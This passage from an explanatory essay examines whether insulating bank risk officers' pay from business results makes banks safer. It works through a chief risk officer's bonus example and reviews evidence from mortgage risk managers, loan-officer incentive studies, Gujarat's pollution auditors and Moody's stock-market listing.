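From earlier bonuses, the officer also has €240,000 in deferred shares, €240,000 in deferred cash, and €120,000 in vested shares that the officer cannot yet sell. Five years of identical bonuses would leave roughly these amounts outstanding under the EU's minimum deferral rules if the share price stayed flat.

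One year, property lending earns nothing. The bank's profit and return on equity fall by 40%, it cuts its bonus pool by 40%, and its share price drops by 25%. The officer meets every risk-management objective, which earns the full 70% of the scorecard tied to them, and receives 60% of the remaining 30%, for a total of 88% of the target. With the cut to the bonus pool, the bonus is €400,000 × 0.6 × 0.88, or €211,200.

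| Part of the officer's pay | Normal year | Bad year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | €600,000 | €600,000 | None |
| Bonus for the year | €400,000 | €211,200 | −€188,800 |
| Shares from earlier bonuses | €360,000 | €270,000 | −€90,000 |
| Deferred cash from earlier bonuses | €240,000 | €240,000 | None, unless the bank applies malus |

The officer is €278,800 worse off, although the bank never measured them on property lending and has arguably kept to the EU rule as the EBA interprets it. Separation still made a difference, because a bonus that depended only on property lending would have disappeared entirely.

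Most of the reduction in the bonus came from the pool. Leaving return on equity out of the scorecard would have raised the officer's bonus by only €28,800, to €240,000. A bank that removes profit from the scorecard but still funds the bonus from a top-down pool has therefore fixed only the smaller part of the problem.

The officer would lose the same amount if they persuaded the bank to stop lending to property developers and the division's profit disappeared as a result, assuming investors reacted in the same way. If the officer sees a 50% chance that the bank will take this advice, the expected cost of giving it is €139,400. Against this, the officer has to weigh what they would lose if the lending continued and the loans later went bad. A junior risk officer with a €20,000 bonus, calculated in the same way, would lose only about €260 if a desk that normally brings in 1% of the bank's profit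 earned nothing.

### Feedback from business heads

Some of the banks in the Federal Reserve's review used comments from other departments when they set bonuses. In a 360-degree review, for example, an employee's managers, colleagues and subordinates give their opinions. A head of trading could use such a review to reduce a risk officer's bonus, even if the bonus did not formally depend on trading profits. At some banks, managers could also adjust control staff's bonuses at their discretion.

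The Federal Reserve recommended clear policies, a written record of each adjustment and checks by internal audit. These should expose a crude reprisal, such as a bonus cut the month after an officer blocked a deal. A complaint that an officer is slow or uncooperative is much harder to audit, since it may well be true. KPMG faced this difficulty when it investigated Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS.

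The Basel Committee wanted managers in the control function, rather than the business line, to appraise control staff and sign off the appraisals. It also suggested that the chair of the board's risk committee contribute to the chief risk officer's review. Under this arrangement, a head of trading can no longer write the risk officer's appraisal but can still comment on it. Banning such comments would have a drawback too, because a bank needs to know if a risk officer ignores urgent questions or doesn't understand the products.

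At many of the 25 banks, control, finance and risk staff contributed to other employees' performance reviews, for instance by rating their "risk awareness". If a bank also asks traders to review risk officers, each side can affect the other's bonus, so both have a reason to be generous. The Federal Reserve considered the two practices separately and did not discuss what happens when a bank combines them.

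### Promotion, dismissal and resignation

Promotion and dismissal can each matter more to control staff than a bonus, but the Federal Reserve did not discuss either in its findings on their pay. Suppose a risk officer hopes to move to a trading job that pays €200,000 a year more. If blocking a trade reduces their chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, they lose an expected €20,000 for each year they would have held it. They face this loss even if their bonus does not depend on business results, and it may be as large as the whole annual bonus.

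Business lines have many more very highly paid jobs than control functions. Banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area paid 2,266 people at least €1 million in 2024, according to the EBA's *High earners Dashboard* (2026). Of these, 904 worked in investment banking and 53 in independent control functions. The EBA did not say how many people each area employs, so the figures don't show a person's chance of earning that much. But they suggest why an ambitious risk officer might want to stay on good terms with the head of an investment bank.

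A bank could forbid such moves or require a long gap before them. But it would then find it harder to recruit people who want a varied career, and its business lines would lose managers who know how risk control works.

Dismissal is the most severe form of pressure. The EU Directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role, but it does not give ordinary risk officers the same protection.

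Deferred pay can also discourage an officer from resigning in protest. The EBA's survey found that banks often applied malus to individuals only after severe compliance breaches or voluntary departures. On those terms, the chief risk officer in the example could forfeit all €480,000 of deferred shares and cash by resigning before the bad year in protest at the property lending.

A new employer might make up the loss. The FSB wanted to discourage such payments because they let reckless traders escape the consequences of their decisions. But the payments also mean that a risk officer who leaves over a point of principle loses less money for being honest.

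### Recruitment and standing

Simply cutting control staff's bonuses will weaken most of these links, but it may also drive away capable people and lower the standing of those who stay. The international standards of 2009 address this problem by calling for pay that matches the importance of the role, and the Basel Committee added that the mix of fixed and variable pay should be weighted towards fixed pay.

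Pay that is insulated from business results doesn't have to be low. The bank in the example could replace the chief risk officer's bonus with a salary of €1 million. In the bad year, this would cost the bank €188,800 more than the original arrangement, or about 0.016% of its reduced profit.

The cost is more serious for a bank with thousands of control staff, because it cannot easily reduce salaries when profits fall. The FSB (2013) reported that a few jurisdictions had a similar concern about the EU's limit on bonuses. They feared that banks would raise fixed pay, leaving less of total pay open to malus and clawback.

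There is little evidence on whether insulated pay has made control staff harder to recruit. In 2013 the FSB reported that national authorities had yet to see real evidence that its pay standards had made it harder for firms to recruit and retain talent. No firm had used the FSB's procedure for complaints about unfair competition between countries. But these findings cover employees in general and rest on supervisors' impressions. The complaint about control staff is mainly that they compare their pay with that of traders at the same firm.

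Figures on control staff's fixed and variable pay would at least show whether banks had replaced their bonuses with higher salaries. For all bank employees who earned €1 million or more in 2024, the EBA put variable pay at 98.5% of fixed pay on average, up from 87.8% the year before. It gave no separate figure for the 53 of them in control functions. In its 2011 survey, the EBA collected ratios for executives and for other material risk takers, but did not separate control staff from the traders and lenders they check.

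## Have these pay rules made banks safer?

There is good evidence that a bank makes safer loans when independent risk staff can refuse them, but much less evidence that the way it pays those staff makes a difference. Researchers have mostly asked whether risk staff reduce losses at all, or whether banks with highly paid risk chiefs are safer. The pay rules depend on the narrower claim that if two banks have equally capable and powerful risk staff, the one that insulates their pay from business results will get into less trouble. The best evidence for that claim is indirect, because it comes from loan officers, who are not control staff.

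### Risk managers who can refuse a mortgage

The strongest evidence that risk staff matter comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), which studied 76,372 mortgage applications to one large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers dealt with the customers, and their pay depended on the volume of loans they made. Risk managers received a fixed salary. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants and saw only the riskier applications.

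A computer system picked out those applications. The loan officer entered details such as the applicant's income and debts, and the system produced a credit rating (1 was the best) and the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. If these were good enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. The system rejected applications with the worst ratings outright, and the rest needed a risk manager's approval. About 11% of the applications in the study went to a risk manager, and risk managers approved roughly 80% of them.

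Within two years, 3.18% of the loans that risk managers approved had defaulted, against 2.81% of those that loan officers approved alone. But the risk managers got the harder cases, so Berg compared applications just on either side of the cutoff for needing their approval. From May 2009, customers who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value needed a risk manager's approval if they were rated 6, but not if they were rated 5. Of the customers rated 6, 2.54% defaulted, against 4.36% of those rated 5, even though 6 is the worse rating. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimated that the risk managers had cut the default rate by about two-thirds, or 2.8 percentage points. There was no such drop before May 2009, when neither group needed a risk manager's approval.

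The rule change in May 2009 allowed a second test because it brought in risk managers for some combinations of rating and loan size but not others. The odds of default on the affected loans fell by almost 60% relative to loans the change did not affect. The published version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), also reports an overall reduction in defaults of more than 50%.

Some loan officers tried to avoid the risk managers by changing the figures they had entered. Berg used the original entries to work out which loans should have gone to a risk manager, and the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, found the same behavior in loans that were decided entirely on this kind of data, with no risk manager involved. Loan officers with volume-based pay increasingly entered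 an application several times to get it over the cut-off, and the loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A formula is therefore a poor substitute for an independent checker if the people who supply its data earn more from an approval.

Fewer defaults are not necessarily good for a bank, since a risk manager could prevent all of them by refusing every loan. Berg roughly estimated what the refused loans would have cost the bank. Applications that needed a risk manager's approval were about a third less likely to end in a loan. If 5% of the whole group would have defaulted within two years, and only 2.5% of the approved loans did, then about 10% of the refused ones would have defaulted, or about 5% a year. (The 2014 draft says 15% over the two years, but its own formula gives 10%.) The bank expected to recover 69% of the money when such loans defaulted, so it would have lost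 about 1.5% a year to defaults, against an average margin of about 1%. On these figures, refusing the loans saved the bank money, though less than the draft suggests.

Berg could not measure how much of this was due to the risk managers' fixed salary, because their pay never varied. They also differed from the loan officers in that the bank blamed them, and not the loan officers, when too many loans defaulted, and they did not deal with customers face to face. And they gave each application a second look, which might have caught some mistakes however the bank paid them. Berg found that their effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, and for new and existing customers. This makes it less likely that they were mainly correcting beginners' errors or stopping favours to old customers, but it doesn't show whether the salary or the fear of blame made them careful.

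The bank also gave its risk managers the final decision, so p was close to 1 in the earlier formula for a checker's personal cost. Jo Dawson's group risk function at HBOS had no veto, so Berg's result doesn't show that staff in her position would have prevented any losses. Berg's study also covers only household mortgages, which are simpler and more numerous than the CDOs that caused UBS's heavy losses.

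### Whole banks and their risk chiefs

It is harder to measure the effect of risk staff on a whole bank, because banks differ in so many other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to do this for 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they scored the strength of the bank's risk management. The score combined six facts:

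- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The study's main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of days in a year. The average was 4.7%. When different banks were compared, a score one standard deviation higher went with a tail risk 5.4% lower in the following year. When each bank was compared with itself over time, the same difference in score went with a tail risk 13.2% lower, which would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

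Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and build stronger risk departments, so the departments may not be the cause of the lower risk. Some of the study's findings support this objection. Banks with high tail risk in 1998, during Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last a long time. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent attitude, but not the effect of a change in attitude. For example, a new board might sell risky assets and promote the risk chief in the same year.

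Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998. The link with lower tail risk remained, although they said the two explanations were still very difficult to separate. The result within banks also depends on how the score is calculated. In an internet appendix, they tried one version with fixed weights and another that added whether the risk chief reported to the board. In both, the comparison between banks held up, but the comparison within banks was no longer statistically significant.

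Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a very different conclusion about chief risk officers. Their paper, *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them had appointed such officers. Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017) reported that the study covered the 157 largest American banks, and that big banks with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

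Pernell and her colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that risk chiefs came to the job aiming to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and saw a wide safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Derivatives helped them bring the bank's risk right up to its permitted limit, according to the American Sociological Association's account of the study. The second is that other managers may have policed themselves less because they thought the new risk chief was already dealing with risk, according to the University of Toronto.

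This evidence has a similar weakness to Ellul and Yerramilli's, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk chief first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk management, which fits that explanation as well as the one Pernell and her colleagues prefer. A bank can also hold more derivatives without losing more money.

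Pay may have contributed as well. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010), a paper on the limits of financial models, states without giving figures that most chief risk officers at the time received stock options and annual bonuses that depended partly on the firm's profits. It proposed paying them for the firm's stability instead and having them report directly to the board. Stock options would have given a risk chief a personal reason to see unused risk limits as waste. But if risk chiefs sincerely believed their job was to use those limits to the full, insulating their pay would not have changed their minds.

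Evidence on board risk committees is no more encouraging. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting one up does not reduce a bank's risk on average, though they argue that a committee can still be valuable. A bank that sees its risks more clearly may decide to take more of them, a possibility that *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also raises.

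These findings can be reconciled with Berg's. The risk managers in the mortgage study had a narrow task, the power to refuse loans, and accountability to the bank for defaults. A chief risk officer may have none of these, and a bank can create a new committee or title without providing them.

### Does it help to pay the risk chief more?

Ellul and Yerramilli included the risk chief's pay because they took it as a sign of power. An executive who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is probably hard to ignore. Regulators had a related concern in 2009, that low pay would undermine control staff's authority.

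Ellul and Yerramilli examined this pay measure separately from the rest of the score, with mixed results. Banks that paid their risk chiefs relatively well had lower tail risk than other banks, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they compared each bank with itself over time. In the crisis years, high relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a more experienced and active board committee. The link between pay and tail risk may exist simply because well-run banks pay their risk chiefs well.

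The pay data are also poor. American companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the measure contains a chief risk officer's actual pay in only 20.5% of the observations. If a bank's risk chief was outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-ranked executive. If the bank had no risk chief, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. They argue that these estimates make a link harder to find, since the true figures were probably lower.

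The study's measure of pay also makes it hard to use for judging the pay rules. Ellul and Yerramilli compared the risk chief's pay with the chief executive's, but counted shares and options only for the chief executive. Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million and the risk chief $3 million. The ratio is 30% if the bank pays the risk chief entirely in cash, but 15% if it pays half in shares. A high ratio can therefore mean either that the risk chief has high standing or that little of their pay depends on the share price. The ratio also does not show whether a cash bonus depended on the bank's profit, so it cannot separate the effect of standing from the effect of insulation.

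Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found a similar link in subprime mortgages, the loans at the centre of the crisis. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's summary, lenders had lower default rates if their risk managers received a larger share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives. Default rates measure bad decisions more directly than share prices do. However, the higher pay may not have caused the lower default rates, because a lender that takes risk seriously may both pay its risk manager well and choose its borrowers carefully. There is also some doubt about whose pay the measure covers, because Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe it as a measure of the chief financial officer's power.

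Keys and colleagues mainly studied the regulation of lenders that made mortgages in order to sell them, and found that the more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. A lender that sells its mortgages passes most of the later losses to someone else, so it has less reason to listen to its risk manager, whatever it pays that manager.

Neither result specifically supports separating risk managers' pay from business results. If their total pay included large bonuses linked to profit, the pay of the best-paid managers also depended most on their firm's results. The finding would then suggest that a high position in the firm can make up for a conflict of interest, or that the conflict did little harm.

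### What volume pay does to a loan officer's judgement

The best evidence that pay can distort a judgement about risk comes from research on loan officers. Their work resembles a risk officer's because they judge whether an applicant is likely to repay, and researchers have changed how they are paid and measured the effects.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran an experiment with commercial bank loan officers who assessed loans under different pay schemes. The loans were small-business loans in an emerging market. Cole and colleagues compared three schemes:

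- The officer earned a reward for each loan they approved, whatever happened to it.
- The officer earned a small reward for approving a loan, but only if the borrower repaid.
- The officer earned a large reward if the borrower repaid and paid a penalty if the borrower defaulted.

Loan officers with the strongest incentives to be right examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The most important result for control staff is that officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky under permissive incentives than when their pay depended on how the loans performed. This was true even of trained professionals with many years of experience. Permissive incentives therefore affected the officers' stated view of the risk as well as their approvals.

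The ratings alone cannot show whether the officers skewed them deliberately or unconsciously. Either way, the written assessments that a bank relies on are worse. The officers' response to money did not depend on how optimistic, overconfident or risk-averse they were, which suggests that a bank can't solve the problem just by hiring cautious people.

The main weakness is that this was an experiment rather than ordinary work at a bank. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studied a bank that moved some of its own loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. Those officers made 31% more loans than before, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%.

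The increase in the default rate understates the damage. If the officers made 100 loans before the change and five defaulted, they would make 131 after it, and at a default rate of 6.2%, about eight would go bad. That is an increase of more than 60% in bad loans, and those loans would probably be larger too.

Judged by their recorded figures, the approved loans looked no riskier than before, so a risk department that watched only those figures would have seen nothing wrong. Agarwal and Ben-David found that the officers gave more weight to "hard" information, such as recorded figures, when deciding whom to approve. They apparently made less use of "soft" information, such as an impression that an applicant was hiding something. The bank's statistical model of defaults also lost its predictive power.

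It is less clear how much of the harm came from bad judgement. The bank introduced the new pay to encourage officers to look for customers, and it worked. The officers may have brought in worse applicants as well as judging them less carefully. An early version of the study, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), put the rise in defaults at 28% and attributed it to lax approval and aggressive loan terms. It also found that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to turn out badly, apparently because officers hurried to raise their totals. The later version puts more emphasis on the search for customers.

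### Why loan officers are not control staff

Loan officers work in the first line of defence, where their job is to bring in business, and a bank expects them to want the loan to go ahead. Control staff rarely look for customers, so a risk department would not see the part of the damage that came from chasing new applicants.

The incentives also differ greatly in strength. A loan officer on volume pay earns more from every approval, but few control staff have bonuses like that, even at banks that do little to separate their pay from business results. The junior risk officer in the earlier example stood to lose only about €260 over a small trading desk's worst year. The experiments show that a strong, direct reward for approving distorts judgement, but they don't show that a weak one does. They are more relevant to a risk officer whose bonus comes from a single desk's profits, or to a chief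 risk officer who could lose six-figure sums by stopping a profitable business.

Cole and his colleagues' results also suggest that a flat salary may not be the best way to pay a checker. The officers in their study worked hardest when they were rewarded for being right and penalised for being wrong. A flat salary removes a reason to approve bad loans, but it gives the checker no financial reason to examine loans more carefully. This is an argument for the rule that control staff's bonuses should depend on their own objectives, as long as the bank can measure whether they did their job well.

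A bank often can't tell whether a risk officer made the right decision. A loan either defaults or is repaid, usually within a few years, but a refused trade never makes or loses money for the bank, so no one can be sure the officer was right to refuse it. If the bank judges officers only by approvals that went wrong, their safest course is to refuse almost everything. The European bank in Berg's study guarded against this by expecting its risk managers to accept a certain share of applications.

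Deferring pay may help less than regulators hope. Cole and colleagues found that deferring pay weakened the effect of performance incentives, as did limiting how much an officer could lose on a bad loan. Deferring a risk officer's bonus may therefore weaken a good incentive as well as a bad one. The officer may care less about a penalty that comes in four years, but perhaps also less about how a refusal will affect shares that vest in four years.

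### What it would take to test the rule itself

None of these researchers compared control staff whose pay was insulated from business results with control staff whose pay was not. The case for the rule is therefore indirect. Independent checkers can prevent losses, and strong rewards for approval distort judgement, so insulating the pay of a checker who would otherwise have such rewards should help. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many losses the rule has prevented.

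A simple comparison of banks before and after the rules would not show whether the rules made them safer. Regulators changed traders' pay, capital requirements and control staff's pay within a few years of each other, so any of these changes could have caused a fall in losses. Supervisors' reviews show that large banks changed how they pay control staff, but this does not mean that losses fell as a result. Large failures are also rare, so a bank may go ten years without one because of good controls or luck.

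A researcher could study the effect of paying senior staff in shares by comparing European banks just above the €5 billion threshold with similar banks just below it, which are exempt from that requirement. The comparison would not show the effect of separating control staff's pay from the business they check, because banks on both sides of the threshold must do that. It also would not isolate the effect of paying risk officers in shares, because the requirement applies to senior lenders and traders too.

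A bank that pays all its credit risk officers partly on the profits of the divisions they check could run a much better test when it stops doing so. It could change the bonuses in half its regions a year before the others, leave the loan officers' pay alone, and compare refusals and later defaults in the two groups. Berg's study shows that a bank's records can support such a comparison. But regulators now forbid or discourage this kind of pay for risk officers, so a bank would need to find records from the years when it was changing its bonuses.

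Britain's 2025 reform, with its wider exemption, may produce some evidence on deferral and payment in shares. But for banks with calendar-year accounts, the first full performance year it covers is 2026, and going by the PRA's figures, most of that year's bad decisions won't come to light until about 2030.

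## What happened when other checkers' pay was separated?

The best evidence for separating checkers' pay from the people they check comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a reform cut false reports by about 80%. But the reform also changed how the auditors got their work, how much they earned and who checked them. Evidence on checkers who hold shares in their own firm mostly supports separation too, but it is weaker because companies rather than researchers decided who got the shares. In laboratory experiments, however, people on a fixed fee still favoured the side they worked for.

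### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollution from the factory's chimneys and drains. Originally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

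The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for the new arrangement, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the auditor reported.
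- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeat readings.

Under the second-year scheme, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000, so the scheme cost no more than the flat fee.

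Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also ordered surprise repeat readings at plants under the old arrangement. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but only 41% did in the repeat readings. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, when only 19% belonged there. Honest mistakes would not cluster in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

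Low prices help explain this. Plants under the old arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At least some auditors were evidently reporting some readings they had not taken.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance from about 29% of readings to about 5%, but it did not end the cheating. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles in smoke, compared with only 14% in the repeat readings.

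Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new arrangement than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the four researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and a few extreme readings account for much of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations,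 although they gave reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed the behaviour of the plants that were likely to be punished. Likewise, separating a risk officer's pay from business results prevents losses only if someone acts on the officer's warnings.

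### Why pay alone cannot take the credit

Every plant in the new arrangement got the whole package, so the trial can't show what the central pool or the flat fee would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors paid a flat fee from a central pool would still have a reason to be lenient, because leniency would bring them more work. Random assignment would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee, skip the work and perhaps take a bribe from the plant.

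The trial offers some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which is different from insulated pay. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new arrangement gradually fell, apparently because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend and to the other plants. The timing is consistent with the bonus causing the jump, but all the auditors in the new arrangement became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused it.

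Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat readings mattered too. At plants under the old arrangement, auditors reported more accurately after a recent surprise visit to one of the plants they audited.

Higher pay is a less likely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but an auditor who had previously taken no readings had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. If extra income alone made audit firms more honest, those working under both arrangements should have improved at all their plants.

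A bank could copy parts of this package by paying its risk officers from a central budget, stopping trading desks from choosing their own officers and rotating officers between desks. The repeat readings are much harder to copy. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney a fortnight later, but nobody can know now whether a bond will default in three years. A bank's central budget also comes from its own profits, whereas the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool.

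Governments have since adopted random assignment more readily than central payment. J-PAL reports that Gujarat introduced it across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants must pay a set price for the audit. India's national rules of August 2025 also require random assignment and bar auditors from projects they have a financial interest in, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave fees and payment to later guidelines, according to *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a payment pool. The trial tested the full package, so a version without the pool or the repeat readings may achieve much less than the 80% reduction.

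### Company lawyers and audit committees with shares

Changing who pays a checker's fee does not remove the conflict of interest when the checker owns part of the company. Researchers have studied this problem in company lawyers, whose position is similar to a chief risk officer's. A general counsel, the company's top lawyer, is supposed to keep the company within the law but often receives shares and bonuses like other executives.

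Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015), in *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, investigated whether pay can compromise a general counsel's judgement, after several American fraud investigations led to lawsuits or indictments against general counsel. They found more aggressive accounting at companies that paid their general counsel highly, and other accounting researchers cite their work as evidence that these lawyers may tolerate or even assist such accounting. But the high pay could be a result of the aggressive accounting, because a company that wants to push its accounts to the legal limit may have to pay more for a lawyer skilled enough to keep them legal. Other research links general counsel to more accurate management forecasts and lower audit fees.

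Research on lawyers in companies' top management teams deals with equity more directly, using delta, the amount an executive gains or loses when the share price moves by 1%. Companies had less securities fraud after hiring a lawyer into the top team, but this reduction was at least two-thirds smaller where the lawyer's delta was one standard deviation higher.

The lawyers with more equity appear to have spent more time on the legal risks of new products and research, which helped the company grow, and less on watching for fraud. They don't seem to have approved frauds they had noticed, and their work on regulatory compliance did not suffer. Equity may therefore affect what a checker chooses to examine, as well as the verdict. This would be hard to detect in a bank, because a risk officer could write only honest, careful reports while neglecting the most dangerous desk.

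However, companies choose how to pay their lawyers. A company that wants its lawyer to be a business strategist may offer a lot of shares and ask for little monitoring. In that case, the shares reflect the kind of job and didn't cause the lawyer to neglect monitoring.

Some researchers have found that American companies were more likely to have to correct their published accounts if they had given more stock options to members of their audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors. The timing of share awards also seems to matter. In a laboratory experiment, students who played committee members and already had shares preferred aggressive accounts. Those who would receive shares later preferred overly cautious accounts, presumably because a low price now would leave more room for a rise. Students who neither had shares nor expected any were the most objective.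 Deferring an award may thus change the direction of a checker's bias without removing it.

There is less evidence on internal auditors. Researchers have mostly asked them how they would handle hypothetical cases, and their answers are a poor guide to what they would do with their own money at stake.

### Moody's after its stock-market listing

Moody's is one of the two largest credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The borrowers pay for the ratings. Until 2000, Moody's belonged to Dun & Bradstreet, a larger company with several businesses. Dun & Bradstreet then spun it off as a separate company with its own shares.

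*Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013) compared Moody's ratings of new corporate bonds with those its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave the same bonds. S&P was a useful comparison because it remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout. Moody's ratings were on average 0.30 of a notch stricter than S&P's from 1995 to 1999, and 0.29 of a notch more generous from 2001 to 2005. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.

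Kedia and colleagues found no change in S&P's own standards that would explain this shift of nearly 0.6 of a notch. They estimated that a rating increase of this size lowers a bond's interest rate by 0.13 percentage points, which would save a company borrowing $500 million about $650,000 a year.

The shift was greatest for large bond issuers, for companies that also bought ratings for complicated mortgage products, and in industries where a third agency, Fitch, was competing hard. These were the cases where Moody's had most to gain. There was little evidence that the higher ratings predicted defaults better. The published version, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), reports that Moody's ratings of structured products, which include CDOs, also became more favourable relative to S&P's.

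After the listing, the price of Moody's own shares depended almost entirely on ratings. Dun & Bradstreet's share price had reflected all its businesses, so a lenient rating policy could move it only a little. In the earlier formula for a checker's personal cost, d therefore increased even for an employee whose holding, H, stayed the same. Moody's did not clearly give its staff more equity after the listing. Dun & Bradstreet granted options worth 2.2% of its shares in 1999, and Moody's granted 2.4% in 2002, after a burst of grants in 2000 and none in 2001. But H did rise for the top executives. The chief executive, John Rutherford, held about 178,000 Moody's shares at the end of 2000 and 396,000 two years later.

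Managers also decided which analysts got the options. Mark Froeba, who had worked at Moody's, told the official American inquiry into the financial crisis that compliant analysts received better reviews and more promotions, bonuses and equity than uncooperative ones. If he was right, who awards the equity matters more than the total amount awarded. Raymond McDaniel, who later became chief executive, testified that he had seen no particular difference in the company's culture after the listing.

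Pressure from shareholders tends to favour revenue over accuracy at a rating agency, because the agency knows its revenue every quarter but may take years to learn whether a rating was right. Kedia and colleagues pointed to this difference in timing, though they took the opposing argument seriously. Some legal scholars have argued that a stock-market listing should make professionals at law firms more careful, because the share price will fall if the firm loses its reputation.

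The study covers a single listing, so something else that affected Moody's more than S&P could have caused the shift. It also measures only the difference between the two agencies, so it does not show that S&P's ratings were good. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that both agencies later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, so S&P's position inside a larger company had not protected it from commercial pressure.

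In a follow-up study, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that Moody's also gave relatively favourable ratings to companies in which its own large shareholders had invested. The effect was stronger when the investment was larger or had lasted longer. This suggests that an agency's owners can influence its judgements in ways that changing analysts' bonuses would not prevent.

Duflo and colleagues also cite research comparing two teams within one agency. The internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Because the surveillance team was further from the business, it is a closer parallel to a bank's control staff than the listing of Moody's is. But the teams also did different jobs, so pay may not explain the gap.

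### Auditors' shareholdings and analysts' bonuses

American regulators have gone further with company auditors than with bank control staff. An accounting firm may not audit a company if the firm or anyone working on the audit owns shares in that company. The ban also covers their spouses and senior colleagues who could influence the audit. Even small direct holdings are banned, which reduces H to zero. Banking rules, by contrast, often require senior control staff to hold shares in their bank.

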